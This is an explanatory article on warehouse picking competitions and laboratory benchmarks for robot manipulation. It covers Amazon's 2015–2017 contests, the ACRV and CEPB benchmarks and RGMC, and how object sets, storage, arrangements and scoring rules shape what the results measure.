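# Warehouse picking competitions as benchmarks for robot manipulation: how they are designed and scored, and what the results measure

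## The picking task and the competitions built on it

In a warehouse picking competition, autonomous robots take specified products from shelves or boxes of mixed goods, under the same rules for every team. The task is a simplified version of a job that warehouse workers do by hand. Amazon ran the best-known competitions once a year from 2015 to 2017, and university laboratories have since built further tests on the same objects and ideas. Researchers use the competitions as benchmarks for comparing robots.

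### What a picker does

Workers at an Amazon warehouse separate incoming stock into single items and put them into storage (stow them), while a database records where each item went. When a customer orders an item, software directs a picker to it. Joe Romano, an organiser of the first contest, described this routine in Robohub's *Amazon Picking Challenge* (2014). In many warehouses, a mobile robot now brings a movable shelf unit (a pod) to the picker's station. The picker looks into one of the pod's compartments (a bin), recognises the product, pulls it out and puts it into an open plastic container (a tote) bound for packing. A person takes about 5 to 10 seconds per item, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016), a paper by organisers and participants of the 2015 contest.

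Storage space costs money, so Amazon packs its bins densely and puts unrelated products side by side. A typical bin holds two to eight items, according to *Vulcan Pick*, an account by Park, Kulick and colleagues at Amazon of a picking robot that worked in a live warehouse for six months. People cope with this mixture easily, but industrial robots rarely encounter it, because engineers arrange the workplace or the parts to suit the machine.

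A robot picking from a warehouse bin knows the item's position only to within a few dozen centimetres. The item might be a floppy bag of rice, a necklace or a packet of biscuits that must arrive uncrushed. It may be folded in half, or its maker may have changed the packaging. The organisers of the 2015 contest chose and ordered all 25 products in advance, but some of the rubber ducks still came in a plastic bag and some without, which made a large difference to the robots' vision. Clutter, meaning other items that touch, cover or crowd the target, hides part of the target from the camera and blocks the gripper's way in.

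### The steps of a pick

A run starts with a work order, the list of items the robot must pick. In 2015 the organisers gave each team a text file with this list and the contents of every bin, in place of the database a real warehouse would have.

The robot first has to find and identify the item. It takes pictures of the bin, separates the objects in them, decides which one is the target and estimates its pose (position and orientation). One 2015 entrant, Team K, instead had its robot pick up an item first, identify it in the gripper and put it back if it was the wrong one.

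Next the robot chooses where to hold the item. A suction cup needs a reachable patch of surface, preferably flat, while a pair of fingers needs two opposite sides with free space beside each. A motion planner can then compute a collision-free path in advance, from a model of the arm and its surroundings. Five of the 25 teams that Correll and colleagues surveyed did not use one, including the winner, whose robot corrected its course as it moved, using the camera, a pressure sensor and the forces on the arm. Planning can also fail when the model is incomplete. Team A.R. had looked very promising in the warm-ups, but in its official run the planner turned the gripper in a way that wound the vacuum hose around the arm, because the team had not properly allowed for the hose.

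To attach, the robot presses a suction cup against the item or closes its fingers on it. Extracting the item is often difficult. The robot had to tilt a large cracker box in the 2015 set to get it out of its bin, and a paperback held by one cover could fall open and catch on the shelf. Gravity keeps neighbouring items down when a robot lifts an item out of a box, but they can slide out too when it pulls an item forwards off a shelf. The pulled item also drops suddenly once the shelf no longer supports it, as Park and colleagues explain.

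The robot then carries the item to the tote without dropping it and releases it. Finally, it checks whether it picked up an item and whether that item is the right product. Amazon's later system confirms the item's identity again after extraction. Detecting a failure lets the robot try again or move on to another item, instead of delivering the wrong product or carrying an empty gripper to the tote.

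Small error rates add up over the steps of a pick. If each of the seven steps (identify, choose a hold, plan, attach, extract, place, check) succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole pick would succeed only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70), unless the robot caught its own errors. About half the teams in the 2015 contest scored nothing, which Correll and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of integrating components that were often impressive on their own.

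### Grippers, cameras and the objects that defeat them

The end-effector is the tool at the end of the robot arm. A suction cup is the simplest kind to aim because it needs only one area of contact, and it can reach an item with others close on both sides. Suction fails where air leaks through or around the item's surface. In the 2015 set, the two products it handled badly were the metal mesh pencil cup and the foam balls. Some teams used ordinary vacuum cleaners, which move enough air to hold an item despite a gap at the edge of the cup but are slow to release it.

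Fingered grippers range from two parallel jaws to hands modelled on the human one. They squeeze, so they can hold mesh and foam, but their fingers must fit into the bin and press on the item from opposing sides. Many simple jaws open only over a narrow range of widths, and the 2015 organisers chose boxes of different sizes to expose this limit. An item flush against the wall leaves no room for a finger, so the team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) added a thin, spatula-like nail to scoop such items up. Soft grippers are less common; one type is a bag of loose grains that moulds itself around an object and stiffens when a pump draws out the air.

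How hard an object is therefore depends on the tool. D'Avella, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Cluttered Environment Picking Benchmark (CEPB) for Advanced Warehouse Automation*, rated 40 objects separately for three kinds of gripper and for vision. A few of the ratings show how far they diverge:

| Object | Parallel jaws | Suction | Soft gripper | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracker box | easy | easy | hard | easy |
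| Foam brick | easy | hard | easy | easy |
| Joke book | hard | easy | medium | easy |
| T-shirt | medium | hard | hard | medium |
| Key | hard | hard | medium | medium |
| Pencil cup | medium | medium | medium | hard |
| Wine glass | hard | hard | medium | hard |

The gripper ratings come from 75 questionnaires in which robotics researchers imagined each object in various positions, so they reflect expert opinion, not trials. They do not always match experience. The pencil cup is rated "medium" for suction, for example, but the 2015 organisers and participants counted it among the objects that are difficult to pick up by suction. Several teams in Amazon's later contests combined suction and fingers in one tool because they found neither reliable across the full range of goods.

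Most teams have relied on depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in the picture as well as its colour. The common types either project a pattern of light and observe how surfaces distort it, or time how long the light takes to return. Both need the light to come back, but glass and clear plastic let it through, shiny wrapping reflects it away, and black surfaces absorb much of it. Mesh returns a patchy mixture of the object and whatever lies behind it, and a very small item covers too few points to stand out. *The ACRV Picking Benchmark* (Leitner, Tow and colleagues, 2016) deliberately includes some objects that cheap depth cameras cannot see at all. The cameras measure soft objects well enough, but the objects change shape and no longer fit the stored model. Colour helps to fill such gaps, and 16 of the 2015 teams used it to recognise objects. However, it varies with the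 lighting, and one team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the overhead lights of the convention hall.

### Competitions, physical benchmarks and image datasets

A competition fixes nearly everything except the robot and its software. All teams work with the same objects and kind of shelf, under the same time limit and judges, in one hall in one week. The result covers the whole system, which has to work outside the team's own lab. The shared conditions no longer exist once the event is over. Leitner and colleagues, who took part in Amazon's 2016 contest of 16 teams, complained that an outsider could not repeat the test without the company's own shelf, the objects, the placing instructions and the scoring details.

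A repeatable physical benchmark fixes a set of objects that anyone can buy and a written protocol for setting up, running and scoring the test. The place, the date and the people running it can vary. Laboratories can repeat the test as often as they like, but they mostly do so on their own premises and score themselves. Benchmarks differ in how much of the scene they fix. Leitner and colleagues supply printed stencils that mark where each object goes. D'Avella and colleagues have the user shake the objects in one box and tip them into another, and they adjust the score for how much the objects cover each other.

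An image dataset has fixed pictures and correct answers, so programs can be compared on identical input without a robot. Physical tests can't quite provide identical input. The companion *CEPB dataset*, for example, contains about 1.5 million computer-generated images of cluttered scenes. But labeling every object correctly doesn't show that a program can get a robot to hold one. The pictures may also differ from what a given robot sees, because cameras and viewpoints vary widely between robots.

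### From Amazon's contests to RGMC

Amazon announced its Picking Challenge in September 2014. Romano (2014) wrote in *Amazon Picking Challenge @ ICRA 2015* that the contest was meant to strengthen the ties between industrial and academic robotics and "promote shared and open solutions" to automation problems in unstructured surroundings. He worked for Kiva Systems, which made the pods and their mobile robots and had been bought by Amazon in 2012. The first contest took place in Seattle in May 2015, at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA). Twenty-six teams entered, and each robot had 20 minutes to pick twelve items.

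The second contest took place in Leipzig at the end of June 2016, during the RoboCup robot championships, as RoboCup (2015) had announced. It added stowing to the picking task. For the third, in Japan in July 2017, Amazon renamed the contest the Amazon Robotics Challenge and had the teams build their own storage. Amazon's *Australian Centre for Robotic Vision from Australia Wins Grand Championship* (2017) gives the contest's purpose in almost the same words as before.

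Amazon did not hold a fourth competition and does not appear to have given a public reason for stopping. It remained interested in the problem. In February 2018 a group at the University of Bonn, which had competed the year before, reported an Amazon Research Award for work on cluttered bin picking, and Amazon later developed picking robots of its own.

The laboratory tests began while the contests were still running. The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision (ACRV), which would win in 2017, published the ACRV Picking Benchmark in 2016, with 42 objects and an IKEA shelf in place of the pod. CEPB appeared online in September 2023 and soon became a track of the Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competition (RGMC), held annually at robotics conferences since 2016. *Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competition at the 2024 IEEE/RAS International Conference*, by Calli, Sun and colleagues, lists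 "Picking in Clutter" among that year's tracks in Yokohama. In June 2026 RGMC made the track harder by prescribing the picking order, so that a robot can no longer leave a buried target until last. RGMC plans another pick-in-clutter track for Seoul in May 2027.

### The objection to a company-run contest

From the start, some researchers questioned whether a company as rich as Amazon should divert publicly funded laboratories towards its own research agenda while contributing so little itself. Transport Topics' *Amazon Is Looking for the Perfect Warehouse Worker* (2015) reported that Amazon hoped the event would direct academic research towards automating e-commerce. The budget was $26,000 for prizes and $60,000 for travel, or roughly $3,300 for each of the 26 teams. The winning team, from the Technische Universität Berlin, paid $6,000 to ship its $250,000 robot, which was damaged on the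 way. The team's leader, Oliver Brock, was not sure the university would compete again, and Alberto Rodriguez, who led the MIT team, thought the contest needed ten times the money.

Peter Wurman, a co-founder of Kiva and one of the organisers, told the same reporter that he would push for larger prizes. Prizes rose to $270,000 by 2017, about ten times the first year's sum. The increase answers the complaint that the prizes were too small, but not the one about steering.

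Correll and colleagues addressed the steering question. The group included Wurman and Romano as well as Brock, Rodriguez and other team leaders, so it had a stake in the answer. They replied that critics had said much the same of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster robots run by the US defence research agency, and that the problem is probably inherent in funded challenges. They also argued that participants had gained significant insights, and that robots could succeed in warehouse work sooner than in many other fields. The comparison with DARPA is the weaker part of their reply, because DARPA is a public body and its contests do not turn public research to the benefit of a single private firm.

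A better defence, though not one they made, is that Amazon gave prizes and travel grants only to teams that released their work as open source, so Amazon's competitors could use it too. Correll and colleagues suspected that this condition kept commercial laboratories away, and only three of the 25 teams they surveyed included a company. Amazon also had influence beyond its own events. A co-author of the ACRV benchmark worked for Amazon Robotics, and the company had supported the Australian team's entry in the contest on which the benchmark was modelled.

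## Choosing the objects, the storage and the arrangement

The designer of a picking test must choose the objects, the storage that holds them and their arrangement inside it. All three choices affect the scores and can unintentionally favour one type of robot.

### The products in Amazon's contests

For 2015, the organisers chose 25 ordinary products from Amazon's website to cover a range of difficulties. *A Summary of Team MIT's Approach to the Amazon Picking Challenge 2015* (Yu, Fazeli and colleagues, 2016) lists four kinds of difficulty: large size, small size, reflective packaging and soft shapes. A small item, such as a single boxed spark plug, requires an accurate grasp, but the camera captures too little of it to locate it accurately. Correll and colleagues add fragility, since a robot could easily damage the two paperbacks or crush the packet of Oreo biscuits. Easy items, such as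 a box of coffee stirrers and a whiteboard eraser, gave weaker teams something to pick.

The organisers chose the products for the difficulties they posed, not in proportion to sales, so a robot's success rate on the set is not an estimate of its success rate on real orders. The organisers said the products were representative of a significant share of what an Amazon warehouse handles every day, and that may be true of the kinds of object.

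The set also favoured suction, which worked on all but two of the 25 products. Correll and colleagues concluded that this encouraged teams to use suction alone, as the winner did. Seven teams said afterwards that they would add suction. The count of two assumes a strong flow of air, however, and an object's difficulty can depend on the pump as well as the type of gripper. The MIT team's small suction cup also could not seal against bags or furry surfaces, which would add the bag of cat food and the furry dog toys to the list of difficult products.

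Amazon used 39 products in 2016, including books, boxes, clothing, soft objects and irregularly shaped ones. Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016), in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*, report that their gripper could hold all 39, and they name only the dumbbell and the pencil cup as items for its pinching mechanism. The University of Bonn's team, NimbRo Picking, handled every item with suction alone, although some needed specially designed movements. Schwarz, Lenz and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing*, explain that the team added a second finger only for 2017, when half the items would be new to the team. So the larger 2016 set did little to correct the bias towards suction. Before fixing the set, a designer can check for this kind of bias by counting how many objects each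 common gripper cannot hold.

### When two copies of a product differ

Two copies of the same product are not always identical. In 2015, the rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag. The plastic cups arrived nested in different orders, with either the blue or the red one on the outside, and the crayon boxes came in two designs. A robot that recognises products by their colour or printed picture can fail to recognise such cups and boxes, though one that uses shape probably won't. The bag is a bigger change because it puts a shiny, loose surface between the duck and both the camera and the gripper.

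When the organisers noticed the differences, they let each team choose which version to use in its run. This was a reasonable fix, but two teams could then have the same product on their work orders and face different objects. Correll and colleagues acknowledge that letting teams choose also removed a problem that a working system would have to handle by itself.

A product name is therefore not enough to define a "standard" object. A benchmark also has to specify the size, packaging and printed design, or deliberately include several versions. Leitner and colleagues partly do this in the ACRV benchmark by including the cracker box's weight, 388 g, in its name and supplying labelled pictures of every object. If a manufacturer changes its packaging, a laboratory can see that its copy is different, but it may not be able to buy the old version.

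### Object sets that laboratories can buy

Amazon could send the same objects to all the competing teams. Robohub reported that in 2014 the company offered free items and a shelf to teams that submitted a video. In 2016 it gave the qualifying teams a shelf and items to practice with. A laboratory benchmark usually relies on its users to buy the objects, so how easy they are to obtain matters as much as how difficult they are to handle.

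Leitner and colleagues, working in Australia, could not import one of the 39 products used in the 2016 competition, so they trained their recognition program on the other 38. They also could not obtain the food items in the YCB set, a widely used collection of household objects named after Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. They chose the 42 objects in their own set because these were available worldwide and less likely to be stopped at a border.

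Leitner and colleagues deliberately included objects that are difficult to identify or handle. A baseball and a softball look alike, as do a red and a green toothbrush, and some objects resemble the background of the shelf. The centre of mass of a half-full water bottle shifts when the robot moves it, and the robot is not allowed to turn some items over. The researchers rated each object as easy, medium or hard, once for detection and once for handling. A box of tissues is easy to handle and relatively easy to detect, while a nail is hard to detect and handle.

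The group based these ratings on its experience with its own robot in the 2016 contest. That robot held objects only by suction, so a laboratory whose robot uses fingers may find quite different objects hard. D'Avella and colleagues object to most earlier benchmarks because giving each object a single rating, regardless of the gripper, can encourage one type of gripper over the others.

The CEPB benchmark has 40 objects. According to its object list, 23 come from YCB, nine from Amazon's contests or the ACRV set, and three from T-LESS, an image dataset of parts with little surface detail. Its designers added the other five, including a half-full and a full bottle of Coca-Cola. Two of the T-LESS parts were hard to obtain, so they substituted similar ones that anyone can buy.

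D'Avella and colleagues converted their ratings for the three grippers and for vision into numbers from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard). They then divided the objects into four subsets of ten so that the average difficulty within a subset is the same for all three grippers. The averages below are calculated from their published ratings. The column for a combined tool is an additional calculation that uses the easier of the two ratings for each object.

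| Subset | Jaws, suction or soft gripper alone | Suction and jaws combined | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (e.g. cracker box, mug, scissors) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 (e.g. padlock, baseball, half-full bottle) | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 (e.g. spoon, screwdriver, paper towels) | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 (e.g. wine glass, key, nail) | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The balance works well for robots with a single type of gripper, but not for robots that combine two. For a robot with both suction and jaws, the second subset is no harder to grip than the first. Combined tools are common, and D'Avella and colleagues used one in their own trial of the benchmark. For grippers outside the three types, such as human-like hands, they count every object as medium.

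The ratings are fairly rough. D'Avella and colleagues calculated that, for a population of about 15,000 robotics society members, they needed 68 questionnaires to get a 10% margin of error at 90% confidence. They received 75, but the formula assumes a random sample, and they had distributed the questionnaires among colleagues. For every object and gripper, at least 60% of respondents agreed on the most common answer, so up to 40% may have disagreed.

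The printed lists also contain an error. The dice appear in both the second and the fourth subset, and the T-shirt appears in neither. The ratings show that the T-shirt belongs in the fourth subset, which balances only if it is included. A laboratory that bought its objects from the printed list would be running a slightly different test.

### From the pod to the open box

Amazon used one of its own warehouse pods in 2015, but only the twelve bins in the middle, because typical robot arms could not reach the rest. Even these were at the limit of many commercial arms' reach. The pod had irregularities that a benchmark designer would be unlikely to invent. Yu and colleagues measured bins from 19 to 22 cm high and from 25 to 30 cm wide. Each bin had a lip along its top and bottom edges, so a robot could not simply slide an item out, and the outer bins had another lip at the side. Reflections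 from the metal floor made it hard for the MIT team to locate the shelf with its depth cameras. Some teams failed because they had not modelled the lip properly and their grippers could not get into the bins.

Teams in 2015 could measure the shelf's exact position relative to the robot beforehand, which made the shelf easier to work with than those in a real warehouse, where pods come and go. Amazon used the pod again in 2016, but the position of the whole shelf could vary by 3 cm either way, according to *Integrating Different Levels of Automation* (Hernández, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2018). The bins were dark inside and much deeper than they were wide, so Team Delft built a gripper 40 cm long to reach the back.

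The setup around the storage can also affect scores. Hernandez and colleagues report that all the best teams in 2016 except their own put the tote underneath the shelf and moved a board into place as a ramp, so that dropped items would fall into the tote. This improved their scores, which therefore partly reflect how well the teams caught items they dropped.

Teams in 2017 built their own storage, which could have two to ten compartments and a total volume of up to about 95 litres, or roughly two totes. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) describes the winning team's storage as two red wooden boxes, open at the top and about the size of Amazon's red totes, which let the robot use the same recognition program for the boxes and the totes. The Bonn team also built two red boxes, tilted them by about 5° so that its cameras could see items close to the inner walls, and put scales under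 them to confirm each pick by weight.

| Test | Storage | Compartment size (width × height × depth) | Robot reaches in from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon 2015 | 12 bins of a pod | 25–30 × 19–22 × 43 cm | the front |
| Amazon 2016 | 12 bins of a pod | 28 × 21 × 43 cm | the front |
| Amazon 2017 | built by each team | each team's choice | often above |
| ACRV | 4 bins of an IKEA shelf | 33 × 33 × 39 cm | the front |
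| CEPB | 1 clear plastic box | two box sizes | above |

Open boxes considerably changed how a robot sees and reaches objects. To pick from a shelf, a robot has to move its camera to each bin, look in through a narrow opening and push a long tool horizontally past whatever stands in front of the target. In 2016, Morrison and colleagues found that their robot's jointed arm could hit the shelf even during a simple straight movement. With an open box, a fixed camera can see the whole surface from above, and the tool can come straight down. The winning robot of 2017 suited this kind of storage because it was a frame with a tool that slid along three straight axes. The Bonn team no longer needed the extending mechanism it had used for deep bins, according to slides from NimbRo Picking's *ICRA 2018 Warehouse Automation Workshop* (2018).

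Signs of the difference had already appeared in the 2016 contest, where robots emptied a tote from above in the stowing task and took items from the pod in the picking task. Many teams scored about half as many points in picking as in stowing. Hernandez and colleagues attributed this to items blocking each other on the shelf, whereas in a tote gravity leaves some items within easy reach on top. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because in stowing the robot had to move every item and could always take the easiest one next, while in picking it needed particular items.

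The open boxes of 2017 shifted the difficulty from reaching into a bin to digging through a pile. The picking task put 32 items into 95 litres, or about 3 litres per item, whereas the twelve pod bins of 2015 held 25 products in about 370 litres, or about 15 litres each. At five times the density, items were bound to lie on top of each other, and a target could be at the bottom. The Bonn team's software therefore recorded which items covered which, and the robot moved other items out of the way when it could not reach a target.

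Letting teams build the storage allowed them to explore something useful, because a company that automates a warehouse may well change its shelves to suit the robots. But a score from 2017 measures the storage as well as the robot, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores from the pod. The contest also moved away from the storage Amazon actually used in its warehouses.

Leitner and colleagues instead prioritized a shelf that any laboratory could get. They used the upper four compartments of a white IKEA Kallax, which cost €59 at the time, and covered the back with cardboard from the packaging to make it look more like the pod and to help the cameras. The robot still has to reach in from the front, but the compartments are slightly shallower than those in the 2016 pod and their openings have nearly twice the area. A good result on the Kallax is therefore weaker evidence that a long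 gripper would fit into an Amazon bin.

CEPB uses clear plastic boxes instead of a shelf. The transparency caused difficulty in the trial run, where the program that estimated the objects' positions missed some objects or got their orientation wrong in the cluttered box. Collisions with the box's walls were another main problem.

### Drawing lots, printing stencils and shaking the box

The 2015 organisers prepared five shelf layouts, all with the same maximum score. In each layout, three bins held only the target item, six held the target and one other item, and three held the target and at least two others. Each team drew a layout at random ten minutes before its run, and the organisers then filled the shelf. The robot had to find the items' exact positions itself, so teams could not program its movements in advance.

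The organisers kept the first contest manageable by placing items near the front, side by side, with space around them. They did not stack items, hide one behind another or put two of the same product in one bin. A robot could therefore succeed by avoiding contact with everything except the target. Correll and colleagues point out that this arrangement may have favoured simple grippers, since pulling out a book that stands alone is a very different problem from pulling out one wedged between others.

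The layouts had the same maximum score but were not equally difficult for every robot. Team A.R.'s vacuum hose wound around the robot's arm during a movement that had not come up in testing. The planner chose that movement because the team had drawn a layout with the glue bottle alone in the lower left bin. With another draw, the fault might not have appeared. The arrangement also strongly affects how easy an object is to pick. Robots picked the glue bottle seven times, more often than any other product. It stood upright, away from the walls, and had a bin to itself in four of the five layouts.

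The bins were fuller in 2016 than in 2015. According to jsk_apc's *APC2016 rules*, one team's notes, the lowest of three clutter levels was one or two items in a bin and the highest was five or more. In 2015 the highest level had started at three. Items could lie in any orientation, at the back or against each other, but never completely hid a target. According to Hernández and colleagues, some bins were so cluttered that even a person would have struggled to remove the target.

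In the 2017 final, each team put 16 items into its own storage by hand, and the judges then rearranged them vigorously so that the team could not benefit from a tidy arrangement. The robot had to stow 16 more items and then pick from the result, with no changes allowed in between. The robot therefore created some of the clutter itself, and careless stowing could make its picking harder. This is realistic, but it also means that no two robots faced the same scene.

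The ACRV benchmark reproduces the same scene as closely as possible. The user prints a stencil with numbered grey markers, lays it in a bin as the instructions specify, and places the objects on the markers. For example, the cracker box goes with its front corner over marker 5 and its front edge just covering markers 4 and 5. The four stencils are named after constellations, and users can check their work against a photograph of each finished arrangement. The objects should cover the markers so that the robot cannot use them as visual clues.

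CEPB arranges the objects at random. For a test with one subset, the user puts the ten objects into the larger clear box, shakes it and tips them gently into the smaller one. For a test with all 40, the user shakes each subset in the smaller box and tips it into the larger one. The robot may be given a list of the objects present, but not their positions.

### Repeatability, realism and scripted solutions

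Leitner and colleagues fixed the objects' positions to make the test repeatable. If two robots face the same scene, differences in their results cannot be due to the scene. Fixed placement also lets a designer set up specific problems that shaking a box would rarely produce. In the hardest of the four ACRV arrangements, for example, a DVD is stacked between two books, and the green toothbrush lies so that the robot cannot see its colour.

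D'Avella and colleagues consider the ACRV procedure too rigid. They argue that future industrial surroundings will be unpredictable, and that a test with prescribed positions may not represent the conditions most researchers care about. They also suggest that this rigidity is one reason so few groups have adopted the procedure. That suggestion is not very convincing, because they found only one or two papers using each of the benchmarks they reviewed, including some they criticized for quite different reasons. The point about unpredictability is stronger, because a robot that performs well in four known scenes may have done so because its developers spent months adjusting it to those four.

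In the extreme case, the robot could replay a prepared series of movements without recognising anything. Leitner and colleagues guard against this by supplying several stencils, so that users can create many arrangements, and by requiring users to move the shelf slightly before each run, with each corner staying within a 2 cm square. The shift would probably defeat a script for picking up a nail. It would be much less effective against a script for a cracker box, because the box is several times wider than the shift and a suction cup aimed at its centre would still land on it. Leitner and colleagues did not move the shelf between runs in their own published trial, so the results do not show how well their robot copes with the shift.

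Shaking removes the scripting problem almost entirely, because there are no positions to prepare for, but it also gives every run a different scene. In CEPB's trial with the first subset, the same robot picked five, eight and six of the ten objects in three runs. The run with eight picks had the easiest scene by the benchmark's own measure of difficulty, but the run with five did not have the hardest, so the measure does not fully explain the difference. A laboratory can also influence the result by shaking the box more or less thoroughly, or by repeating the shake until the objects land well separated. D'Avella and colleagues therefore require three consecutive runs and a video that includes the shaking.

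Amazon's contests avoided much of this conflict by keeping the layouts secret. In 2015, the organisers revealed each layout only at the last moment, so teams could face comparable scenes without being able to prepare for them. A published benchmark cannot keep its layouts secret, because anyone repeating the test needs the instructions.

As a possible compromise, Leitner and colleagues suggest that a computer could generate new arrangements that are valid only for a limited time. Every laboratory would face the same scenes during that period but have little time to write a script for them. Someone would have to keep issuing the arrangements, and results from different periods would not come from identical scenes. A laboratory could also run the original four arrangements to compare its results with older ones.

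## Turning a run into a score

At the end of a run, the judges know which items reached the tote, which ones the robot dropped, damaged or took by mistake, and how long the run took. To turn this record into a score, a designer has to decide how much each kind of error matters, and two reasonable rules can rank the same robots in opposite orders.

### Four measures and what they hide

| Measure | Calculation |
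|---|---|
| Attempt success rate | successful picks ÷ picks the robot tried |
| Order completion rate | successful picks ÷ all items on the work order |
| Bin clearance rate | items removed ÷ items in the bin at the start |
| Picks per hour | successful picks ÷ hours taken |

The attempt success rate measures how reliably a robot picks the items it tries, but excludes the items it never tries. A robot that picks six of the twelve items on its work order and doesn't try the rest has an attempt success rate of 100% and an order completion rate of 50%. Hernandez and colleagues report that Team Delft's software rejected many targets in the 2016 contest because it could not find a collision-free path to them. The rate is much higher if rejections like these do not count as attempts. A protocol therefore has to define when an attempt begins, for example when the gripper enters the bin.

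The rate also depends on the objects. *Seg2Grasp* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a suction robot on objects that suited its vacuum gripper. That is reasonable for comparing ways of choosing a suction point, but the success rate is a poor guide to how the robot would do on a shelf that also holds mesh pencil cups.

The method of averaging can also change the score. *CLARO* (2026), which describes a robot system that retrieves a named object from clutter, averages the ratio of successful to attempted grasps over all test episodes. Suppose a robot succeeds with its only grasp in one episode and with one of nine in another. The average of the two ratios is 56%, although only two of the ten grasps (20%) succeeded. *CLARO* also reports how often the system located the right object and how often it delivered it to the basket. These figures help trace failures, since a robot can be good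 at grasping and still fail because it looks for the target in the wrong place.

The order completion rate is the share of requested items that the robot delivers. It doesn't account for the number of tries or any damage. A robot that delivers ten of twelve items after thirty tries and breaks two other products gets the same 83% as one that delivers ten items, each on the first try. The rate also doesn't show how many orders were finished. The 2015 winner picked ten of its twelve items, so its order was incomplete.

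Bin clearance matters when the robot has to empty a container and can take the items in any order, as in stowing. It could mean the share of items removed or the share of bins emptied completely. If a robot leaves one item out of ten in every bin, its clearance rate is 90% by the first definition and 0% by the second. *ManipulationNet* (2026), a system for running the same manipulation tests in different laboratories, uses the first measure for clearing objects from a table and calls it the "declutter rate".

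The last few items are often the hardest. In *Picking Bins Empty*, Töper, Yelvande and colleagues (2026) tested a conventional system on bins that each held a single type of car part. The system recognised the parts from stored models and used grasp points prepared in advance. When every prepared grasp would have caused a collision, it got stuck and a person had to step in. This tends to happen in corners and when a bin is nearly empty. Adding a fallback that chooses grasps directly from the camera data raised the bin clearance rate from 50.9% to 100%. Such a robot can have a good attempt success rate until it gets stuck. Bin clearance doesn't show whether a robot could have found a particular item on request.

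Picks per hour is the score most closely tied to a warehouse's costs, but a robot can raise it by stopping once the easy items are gone. RGMC's *9th Robotic Grasping & Manipulation Competition Summary* (2024) reports a contest in which robots had to clear 20 objects from a box in each of three runs. The THUDA team from Tsinghua University picked 14 objects in 12 min 46 s, then 17 in 12 min 12 s, then 10 in 6 min 45 s. That is 66, 84 and 89 picks per hour, so the third run had the highest rate even though it left half the objects in the box.

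The figure also depends on when the timer runs. In the same contest, it kept running while a team restarted a robot that had stopped after a collision. But after a hardware fault, such as a loose cable, the judge could reset the timer and repeat the trial. A warehouse would have to count the time lost to hardware faults too.

### The points in 2015

Amazon's first contest combined successes and errors in one score. Correll and colleagues give the rules:

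| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Target picked from a bin with one item | +10 |
| Target picked from a bin with two items | +15 |
| Target picked from a bin with three or more items | +20 |
| Bonus for certain difficult products | +1 to +3 |
| Target dropped outside the tote | −3 |
| Item damaged | −5 |
| Wrong item removed and not put back | −12 |

Every layout had three one-item bins worth 10 points each, six two-item bins worth 15 each and three fuller bins worth 20 each, for a total of 180 basic points. The maximum was 190, so the bonuses in each layout must have added up to 10.

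The penalties can outweigh an extra pick. Suppose two robots each pick the targets from the three one-item bins and three of the two-item bins. The cautious robot then stops. The bold robot picks one more target from a two-item bin, but it also removes two wrong items, drops a target and damages one of the products it delivers. The table ignores bonuses and assumes that both robots take the full 20 minutes.

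| | Bold robot | Cautious robot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picks | 7 | 6 |
| Points for picks | 90 | 75 |
| Two wrong items | −24 | 0 |
| One damaged item | −5 | 0 |
| One dropped target | −3 | 0 |
| **Score** | **58** | **75** |
| Attempt success rate | 70% | 100% |
| Order completion rate | 58% | 50% |
| Picks per hour | 21 | 18 |

The bold robot is ahead on order completion and speed, and the cautious one on attempt success and points.

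Similarly, in the contest itself, Team K picked four correct items and scored 15 points, while NUS Smart Hand picked two and scored 32. Team K lost 39 points for removing three wrong items and dropping one target, so its four correct picks had earned 54, unless the judges also deducted points for damage. Without the penalty for wrong items, it would have come third instead of eighth. Team K's robot identified items only after picking them up. The rules allowed for this by not penalizing items that were put back, but the robot failed to return three wrong ones.

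The bin values also strongly affected the ranking. Team Z.U.N. came fifth with a single pick worth 23 points, the most one item could earn. A team with two correct picks and one wrong item came just behind it with 21.

The published results list correct picks, wrong items and drops, but not attempts in which the gripper picked up nothing, so they give only an upper limit on each team's attempt success rate. For Team K, that limit is four out of eight, or 50%.

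### Which items are worth trying

Points and penalties also tell a team which items to leave alone. If a robot succeeds with probability p, an attempt gains points on average when

p × reward > (1 − p) × penalty,

or, rearranged, when p is greater than penalty ÷ (reward + penalty). Applied to the 2015 rules without bonuses, this gives:

| Bin | Reward | If every failure means | Worth trying above |
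|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 10 | a dropped target (−3) | 23% |
| Two items | 15 | a wrong item removed (−12) | 44% |
| Three or more items | 20 | a wrong item removed (−12) | 38% |

After the six picks both robots made, the bold robot attempted four more, and only one succeeded. That 25% success rate is well below the 44% needed in a two-item bin, and the four attempts lowered the robot's score by a net 17 points.

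The thresholds depend heavily on how a robot fails. For a two-item bin, the threshold falls to 29% if the robot removes the wrong item in half of its failures and comes up empty in the other half. If it removes the wrong item and damages it in every failure, the penalty is 17 points and the threshold rises to 53%. A robot that detects its mistakes and puts the item back loses only time, so almost any attempt is worth making. The rules therefore rewarded checking the item as well as grasping it well.

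The threshold is lower for the fullest bins than for two-item bins because the reward rises with clutter but the penalty doesn't. However, a robot is more likely to take the wrong item from a full bin, and it may pull out several.

The penalty of 12 also left little or nothing to gain from emptying a whole bin into the tote. In a two-item bin, a robot that did this would earn 15 points for the target and lose 12 for the other item, for a net score of 3. In a three-item bin, it would earn 20 and lose 24, for a net score of −4. With a much smaller penalty, a robot could have done well without recognising any items.

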